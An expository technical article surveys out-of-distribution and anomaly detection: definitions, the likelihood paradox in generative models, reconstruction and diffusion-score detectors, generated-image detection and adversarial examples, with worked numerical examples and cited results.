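A suspicious input may be far from the normal data, improbable, or from another source. These properties often occur separately, and a detector designed for one can fail on the others.

### Three definitions

Suppose that normal cases follow a distribution P.

- **Off the manifold:** the distance from the point to the data manifold exceeds a stated tolerance. If the data do not form a manifold, one can use the distance to the support of P instead.
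- **Improbable:** the density of P at the point is below a threshold, which users often set so that 95% of normal cases are above it.
- **From another source:** something other than P produced the point. Researchers call such a point out-of-distribution.

Whether a point came from another source depends on how it was produced, not on where it lies. Two sources can produce the same point, so a detector can at best estimate the odds that a point x came from the other source. If the data have density p and the other source Q has density q, these odds are q(x)/p(x) multiplied by the odds before observing x.

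Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that p(x) alone generally gives no information about this ratio. In their example, normal and unfamiliar data are equally common and follow bell curves with standard deviation 1, centred on 0 and 2 respectively. The ratio is then e^(2x − 2). At x = −2 the density of normal data is only 0.05, but the ratio is 0.0025, so the point is almost certainly normal. At x = 1.5 the density of normal data is higher, 0.13, yet the point is 2.7 times as likely to be unfamiliar as normal. A more accurate density model can also be a worse detector. Flagging points of low density under the true model of normal data gives an AUROC of about 86%, while a deliberately wrong model, with its bell curve far to the left, gives 92% because it ranks points by how far to the right they lie.

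Density also depends on the choice of coordinates. Suppose a normal measurement x lies between 0 and 1 and has density 2x, so large values are the densest. If we record x² instead, the density is the same everywhere. If we record x³, small values are the densest. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, show that under weak assumptions an invertible change of coordinates can always make the density uniform. They conclude that even a perfect density model cannot identify anomalies without further assumptions about which coordinates matter.

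The ratio q(x)/p(x) does not depend on the coordinates, because a change of coordinates multiplies both densities by the same factor. A continuous change of coordinates with a continuous inverse also keeps points outside the support outside it. But it can change their distance from the support, so the ball rule, like the density itself, depends on the coordinates, as the difference between pixels and learned features showed.

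### Five hard cases

Suppose a detector trained on photographs of dogs receives these five pictures:

| Picture | Far from dog photographs? | Improbable? | From another source? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static noise | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A cat | Somewhat | Yes | Yes |
| A dog of a rare breed | No | Yes | No |
| A dog with a parrot pasted onto its back | Perhaps only at the join | Yes | Yes |
| A convincing generated dog | Hardly | Not necessarily | Yes |

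Only the static noise is a clear case. The cat is off the manifold of dog photographs but on the manifold of all photographs, so whether it counts as off the manifold depends on which manifold the detector has learned. Li, Lu and colleagues trained a network to tell aeroplanes, cats and lorries apart and then showed it dogs. The Mahalanobis distance in its features separated the dogs from the familiar classes with an AUROC of only 53.7%, because training had not required the network to learn what distinguishes a dog from a cat. Detection improves only slowly as networks get larger. On a harder collection of unfamiliar pictures, even a linear classifier trained on both the familiar and unfamiliar pictures stayed below 95% using the features of the largest network they tested.

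Photographs of the rare breed lie on the manifold, but a detector estimates the manifold only from its training examples. If one dog photograph in 20,000 shows the breed, a training set of 5,000 photographs has a 78% chance of containing none. The detector may then flag a photograph of a normal dog as off the manifold.

A camera could have taken the same picture of a real parrot on a dog. If the editing is good, the edited picture is on the manifold of photographs, and the only evidence of editing is that parrots rarely sit on dogs. A poor edit leaves traces, such as a sharp outline or a shadow that falls the wrong way, and a detector that examines small patches may find them. The generated image of a dog may be both close to the manifold and probable, although it isn't a photograph of a real dog.

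Classifier confidence, another common score, instead measures uncertainty about the label. A normal photograph of several objects can have several correct labels, which can lower confidence. When Li, Lu and colleagues used confidence-based scores to distinguish only such photographs from unfamiliar pictures, the AUROC was around 60%.

### Anomalies on the manifold

A detector that measures distance to the manifold cannot detect anomalies that lie on it. Suppose a thief uses a stolen card to buy groceries for €40. If the bank records only the amount, the shop and the time, the payment can be the same point as an honest one. More training data or a better estimate of the manifold will not help. If fraudulent and honest payments have the same distribution of distances from the manifold, the AUROC is 50%, and a tighter tolerance still flags both at the same rate.

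Recording more variables can move the anomaly off the manifold. If the bank also records the location of the cardholder's phone, its data show that the phone was in another country when the €40 payment was made, which is rarely the case for honest payments. An ordinary chest X-ray filed under the wrong patient's name is normal as a picture but may be abnormal when compared with that patient's earlier X-rays.

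Density can help detect anomalies in sparse parts of the manifold, but it also flags normal points that are rare. Suppose one payment in 1,000 exceeds €5,000 and a tenth of those are fraudulent. A bank that flags every payment above €5,000 will stop nine honest payments for each fraudulent one, and it will still miss a stolen card used for an ordinary grocery purchase.

### The likelihood paradox

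Some generative models can compute the density of any picture. A normalising flow, for example, is an invertible network trained to turn pictures into lists of numbers that look like Gaussian noise. A picture's density is the Gaussian density of its numbers times the factor by which the network stretches volume around the picture. Such a model should be able to detect anomalies, because training raises the density of ordinary pictures and the total probability cannot exceed 1, which leaves less for anomalies.

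Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) found the opposite in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* They trained a flow on CIFAR-10 and tested it on photographs of house numbers. Unseen CIFAR-10 pictures averaged 3.46 bits per dimension and house numbers 2.39, where a lower figure means a higher density. Each picture has 3,072 dimensions, so the density of a typical house number was about 10⁹⁹⁰ times that of a typical CIFAR-10 picture.

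A flow trained on pictures of clothing likewise gave higher densities to handwritten digits than to clothing. Two other types of generative model did the same, and averaging five flows did not help. But a flow trained on house numbers did not give higher densities to CIFAR-10 pictures. Simple pictures tended to get higher densities, and pictures of a single colour got the highest, at 0.59 bits per dimension.

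Nalisnick and colleagues' explanation is that the house-number images sit inside the CIFAR-10 data. The two sets have about the same average colour, but the variance of the house numbers is 11% to 21% smaller, depending on the colour channel. The house numbers therefore lie nearer the middle of the data, where the flow's density is highest. Moving the colours of any picture towards grey also raised the density the flow assigned to it.

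The density can be high at the centre even though few pictures lie there. For a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation 1 in each of 3,072 dimensions, the density at the centre is about 10⁶⁶⁷ times the density at a typical point, but nearly all random draws fall at a distance of about 55 from the centre because the region near it has so little volume. Nalisnick and co-authors therefore later proposed accepting inputs only if their log density is close to the average for normal data. This test would reject a picture at the centre because its density is too high. Le Lan and Dinh object that the test also depends on the coordinates, and that it accepts everything in coordinates where the density is uniform.

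### High density with little probability

A flow trained on images of clothing assigns high density to images of digits but never generates them. In *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024) argue that the model's density around the digits is high only in a very thin region, which holds almost no probability.

A three-dimensional version of their example shows how this can happen. A model spreads nearly all its probability over a flat sheet, with standard deviation 1 in two directions and 0.000001 in the third. It puts the remaining ten-thousandth around a distant thread, with standard deviation 1 in one direction and 0.000001 in the other two. Because the thread is thin in a second direction, its probability occupies a volume a million times smaller. The density at the middle of the thread is therefore 10⁻⁴ × 10⁶ = 100 times the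 density at the middle of the sheet. Yet only one sample in 10,000 comes from the thread, and making the thread thinner would raise its density without increasing that fraction.

The thread has dimension 1 and the sheet dimension 2, so local dimension can reveal the spike. Kamkari and colleagues use two thresholds:

1. If the density is low, flag the picture.
2. If the density is high but the local dimension is low, flag it as well.
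3. Otherwise, accept it.

They estimate the local dimension from the generative model because an anomaly has no nearby training examples to measure distances to. The table gives their results as AUROC in per cent.

| Trained on | Unfamiliar pictures | Flow, density only | Flow, two thresholds | Diffusion, density only | Diffusion, two thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 6.3 | 93.6 | 6.4 | 94.4 |
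| CIFAR-10 | Faces | 39.1 | 65.5 | 36.0 | 64.8 |
| Clothing | Digits | 7.3 | 95.1 | 24.0 | 91.2 |
| House numbers | CIFAR-10 | 98.7 | 98.7 | 99.6 | 99.6 |
| Digits | Clothing | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.6 | 99.6 |

An AUROC of 6.3% means the ranking is almost completely reversed, so flagging high densities instead of low ones would give 93.7%. But doing so would give poor results in the last two rows, and a user does not know in advance whether anomalies will be simpler or more complex than normal pictures. The two thresholds handle both cases with one rule. Two older corrections, one based on how well a picture compresses and one on a second model, failed to handle both. With the flow trained on house numbers, their AUROC on CIFAR-10 fell to 77.1% and 30.2%.

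The figures for two thresholds are somewhat optimistic because, for each false-alarm rate, they use the pair of thresholds that catches the most anomalies, which a user cannot find without having anomalies to test on. Faces also remain hard to detect, at about 65%.

### Rival explanations and remedies

Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, explain the paradox by entropy, which measures how widely a distribution spreads. They start from an identity due to Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem. For normal data P, unfamiliar data Q and a model M, the average log density of normal data minus that of unfamiliar data equals

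D(Q‖M) − D(P‖M) + H(Q) − H(P).

H is the entropy, and D measures how badly the model fits each distribution, with zero for a perfect fit. Suppose M fits P perfectly, and P and Q are bell curves with the same centre and standard deviations of 1 and 0.5. Then D(Q‖M) is 0.318 and H(Q) − H(P) is −0.693, so the difference is −0.375, and the unfamiliar data have the higher average log density. Over 3,072 independent coordinates, this difference corresponds to a density ratio of about 10⁵⁰⁰.

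Kamkari and colleagues reply that such explanations assume that the two kinds of data overlap. A CIFAR-10 photograph is unlikely to also be a picture from the house-number collection, and a perfect model would assign zero density to pictures that never occur. On their account, the model must be wrong about house numbers, but only in a region so small that the error hardly matters in training. Citing earlier work, they say that this region contains house numbers because flows respond strongly to similarities between neighbouring pixels, which both collections share.

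Kim and Yoon tested their explanation by adding noise to the house-number images, which raises their entropy. When the noise had a standard deviation above about 0.01 per coordinate, the AUROC came close to 100%. The geometric account predicts the same result, since a little noise is enough to move a point off a thin manifold.

In practice nobody knows which inputs to add noise to. Kim and Yoon's method therefore adds more noise to inputs whose features, taken from a pretrained network, are less similar to those of stored normal pictures, and then measures the density with a flow. The method works about as well when the flow receives only the noise, without the picture. In that case the flow measures only how much noise the method added, so the useful information comes from the similarity to stored pictures, as in the neighbour rule on learned features.

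*A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) lists several other corrections and criticizes them all for reducing the model to one or a few numbers. The paradox mainly affects images. *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* (2026) examines why it is rare in tables of measurements.

### Moving an input back to the manifold

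Another approach is to move an input to the nearest normal-looking point and use the distance moved as the anomaly score. An autoencoder does this when it rebuilds the input from its narrow layer. Suppose normal data lie on an arc of the unit circle, and the narrow layer holds one number, the position along the arc. The autoencoder may map the point (1.3, 0) to (1, 0), for a score of 0.3.

This can fail because training uses only points on the arc, so nothing makes the network map other points to the nearest place on it. The learned curve may also continue past the end of the arc, and the network will then reconstruct anomalies there perfectly. If the narrow layer holds two numbers, the network can copy every point in the plane, and every anomaly then scores zero. Choosing the right width requires knowing the intrinsic dimension, which is very uncertain for photographs.

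Reconstruction also favours simple inputs. An image of a blank wall is easy to rebuild whether or not it is normal, and a normal photograph of gravel is hard to rebuild. In Goyal and colleagues' speech experiment, an autoencoder did little better than guessing. Training a normalised autoencoder also discourages it from rebuilding points away from the data, and it does much better. In Kamkari and colleagues' comparison, one trained on CIFAR-10 reached 91.9% on house numbers and 88.7% on faces, where it was well ahead of the two-threshold test.

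Diffusion models provide another way to move a point back to the manifold, because the gradient they learn, called the score, points towards the manifold when the noise is small. Multiplying the score by the noise variance σ² gives the step to the model's estimate of the clean picture.

The noise is essential because data exactly on a manifold have no ordinary density and therefore no score, as Song and Ermon (2019) point out in *Generative Modeling by Estimating Gradients of the Data Distribution*. When they trained a network on the original CIFAR-10 images, its loss fluctuated irregularly, but it settled when they added almost invisible noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. They also found that a learned score is unreliable where training data are scarce, which is where anomalies lie. Larger noise spreads the training points into those regions, but it also blurs small departures from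 the manifold.

One diffusion detector adds noise to a picture, uses the model to remove it, and measures the change. After training on CIFAR-10, it scored 87.6% on house numbers and 63.0% on faces in Kamkari and colleagues' tests. Its success is not due to the diffusion model alone, because it also uses a separate pretrained network to compare the pictures.

### Scores that agree and scores that scatter

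Sheng, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Utilizing the Score of Data Distribution for Hyperspectral Anomaly Detection*, use only the direction of the score. A hyperspectral image records a whole spectrum at each pixel, in their data between 102 and 204 wavelength bands. The manifold hypothesis is plausible here because a spectrum depends mainly on the material, the lighting and the mixture of materials within the pixel. Their method, ScoreAD, gives each spectrum an anomaly score as follows:

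1. Make K noisy copies of the spectrum.
2. Compute the diffusion model's score at each copy.
3. Scale each score to length 1, so that only its direction remains.
4. Add up the K directions and take the length of the sum.

Around a point on a circle, the noise pushes about half the copies outwards and half inwards, so their scores point in opposite directions and mostly cancel. With K = 100, the sum has a length of about √100 = 10. Around a point far outside the circle, all the scores point inwards, so the sum has a length close to 100.

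The contrast is weaker in many dimensions. With 150 normal directions and an anomaly one standard deviation of the noise away from the manifold, noise in the other directions largely hides the agreement, and the sum is only about 13 long, hardly more than 10. More copies help, since the part due to agreement grows in proportion to K and the random part only as √K. Sheng and colleagues found that results became much worse when they used too much noise.

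On four images, ScoreAD reached an AUROC between 99.85% and 99.96%, but several of the nine competing methods also came close to 100%. The area under the precision-recall curve is more informative when anomalies are rare, and by that measure ScoreAD averaged 0.81 and the best competitor 0.58. However, Sheng and colleagues tuned the settings on these same images, and on three of them the model also received the spectra of neighbouring pixels. On one image, leaving out the neighbours lowered the AUROC from 99.9% to 96.6%, so the manifold of single spectra does not explain the whole result.

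### Shape before density

A diffusion model at low noise is better suited to finding off-manifold points than improbable ones. Li, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *When Scores Learn Geometry*, show this by expanding the log density of data with noise σ near a smooth manifold:

log p_σ(x) ≈ −dist(x)²/(2σ²) + log p(x*) + other terms.

Here dist(x) is the distance from x to the manifold, x* is the nearest point on it, and p is the density along the manifold. The other terms are a constant that depends only on σ and a term for the manifold's curvature. At σ = 0.01, the first term lowers the log-density by 12.5 for a point 0.05 off the manifold, while the second lowers it by only 2.3 for a point on the manifold where data are ten times rarer. Halving σ raises the first loss to 50 and leaves the second unchanged.

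It therefore takes a much smaller error in the learned score to distort the density on the manifold than to move samples off it. Li, Shen and colleagues prove that if the error grows more slowly than 1/σ² as the noise shrinks, generated samples still gather on the manifold. But an error that stays bounded can produce any distribution on it, and only an error that vanishes guarantees the right one. When they trained a network on points from an ellipse, the samples it generated followed a visibly wrong distribution. The proofs assume a smooth manifold without edges, which photographs probably do not form.

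A detector based on low-noise scores may therefore identify static reliably but be poor at picking out rare breeds of dog. Li, Lu and colleagues found that the size of a diffusion model's training loss fails badly as an anomaly score. This is unsurprising if the loss mainly tracks the local dimension, as in Yeats and colleagues' analysis, because simple pictures then have a low loss whether or not they are normal.

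### Generated images

If generators learn the shape of the manifold before they learn how often each subject occurs, each picture should look realistic on its own even when some subjects appear too often. A wrong frequency cannot be detected from a single picture, so a detector that uses only a picture's position can identify it as generated only if it still lies some distance from the manifold of natural photographs.

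Zhang, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Generated Images by Fitting Natural Image Distributions*, look for that distance indirectly. Their method, ConV, uses DINOv2, a network trained on natural pictures without labels. ConV alters a picture slightly, for example by shifting its colours or blurring it, and compares the network's features before and after. They reason that such a change moves a natural picture along the manifold, which the network has learned to ignore, while a generated picture is already off the manifold, so its features change more. ConV averages over 20 random alterations and needs no generated pictures for training.

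ConV's AUROC averaged 87.1% across nine generators, ranging from 75.3% to 93.0%. On frames from Sora, OpenAI's video generator, it reached 87.7%. AEROBLADE, which checks how well the autoencoder inside certain diffusion models rebuilds a picture, averaged 57.9%. It scored 85.9% on one diffusion generator but below 48% on all three generative adversarial networks, an older type of generator.

The geometric explanation of ConV's result is plausible but not the only one. DINOv2's training data included many ImageNet pictures, so its features may be steadier on natural pictures just because it trained on similar ones. Network size also matters a great deal, since four versions of DINOv2 gave AUROCs between 62.8% and 87.1%, and Zhang and colleagues used the best.

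They acknowledge that the gap shrinks as generators improve. To counter this, they train a normalising flow on the features to push generated pictures away from natural ones. This raised the average to 93.8%, but it requires generated pictures for training, so the detector may learn the quirks of particular generators. The generators in these tests are also several years old, and current ones probably leave a smaller gap.

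### Adversarial examples

Nalisnick and colleagues call an input adversarial if someone has altered it imperceptibly so that a model gives a wrong answer. A common explanation is that the alteration moves the input off the manifold, to a place where training never constrained the model.

Suppose normal data lie along the horizontal axis of a plane, and the task is to tell points on the right from points on the left. The rule "x + 100y is positive" makes no mistakes on normal data, because y is always 0. For the same reason, the training data don't constrain the weight on y. But moving the point (1, 0) down by only 0.011 changes x + 100y from 1 to −0.1, so the rule now places it on the left. A manifold of a few dozen dimensions in a space of thousands has thousands of perpendicular directions like y.

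This account fits the pictures that CLIP confidently matched to captions people would not have chosen, since those pictures vary in far more directions than photographs do. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019) tested the idea more directly in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, partly on computer-generated letters whose manifold they knew. Ordinary adversarial examples did leave the manifold, but the researchers also found misclassified points when they searched only on the manifold. They regard these on-manifold points as errors of generalisation, which more training data can reduce.

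Such errors can be close to almost every normal point even if they are very rare. Suppose a classifier is wrong on one in a million points of a sphere of radius 1 in 500 dimensions. At least half of all points on the sphere then lie within about 0.21 of an error, wherever the errors are, although two random points are typically 1.41 apart. In *Adversarial Spheres* (2018), Gilmer and colleagues trained networks to distinguish two 500-dimensional spheres of different radius. The networks were almost always right on random points, but a search along the sphere found errors near typical points.

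A detector of off-manifold points cannot catch errors that lie on the manifold, however well it measures distance. Such detectors have often failed even on off-manifold adversarial examples, when these were chosen to evade them.
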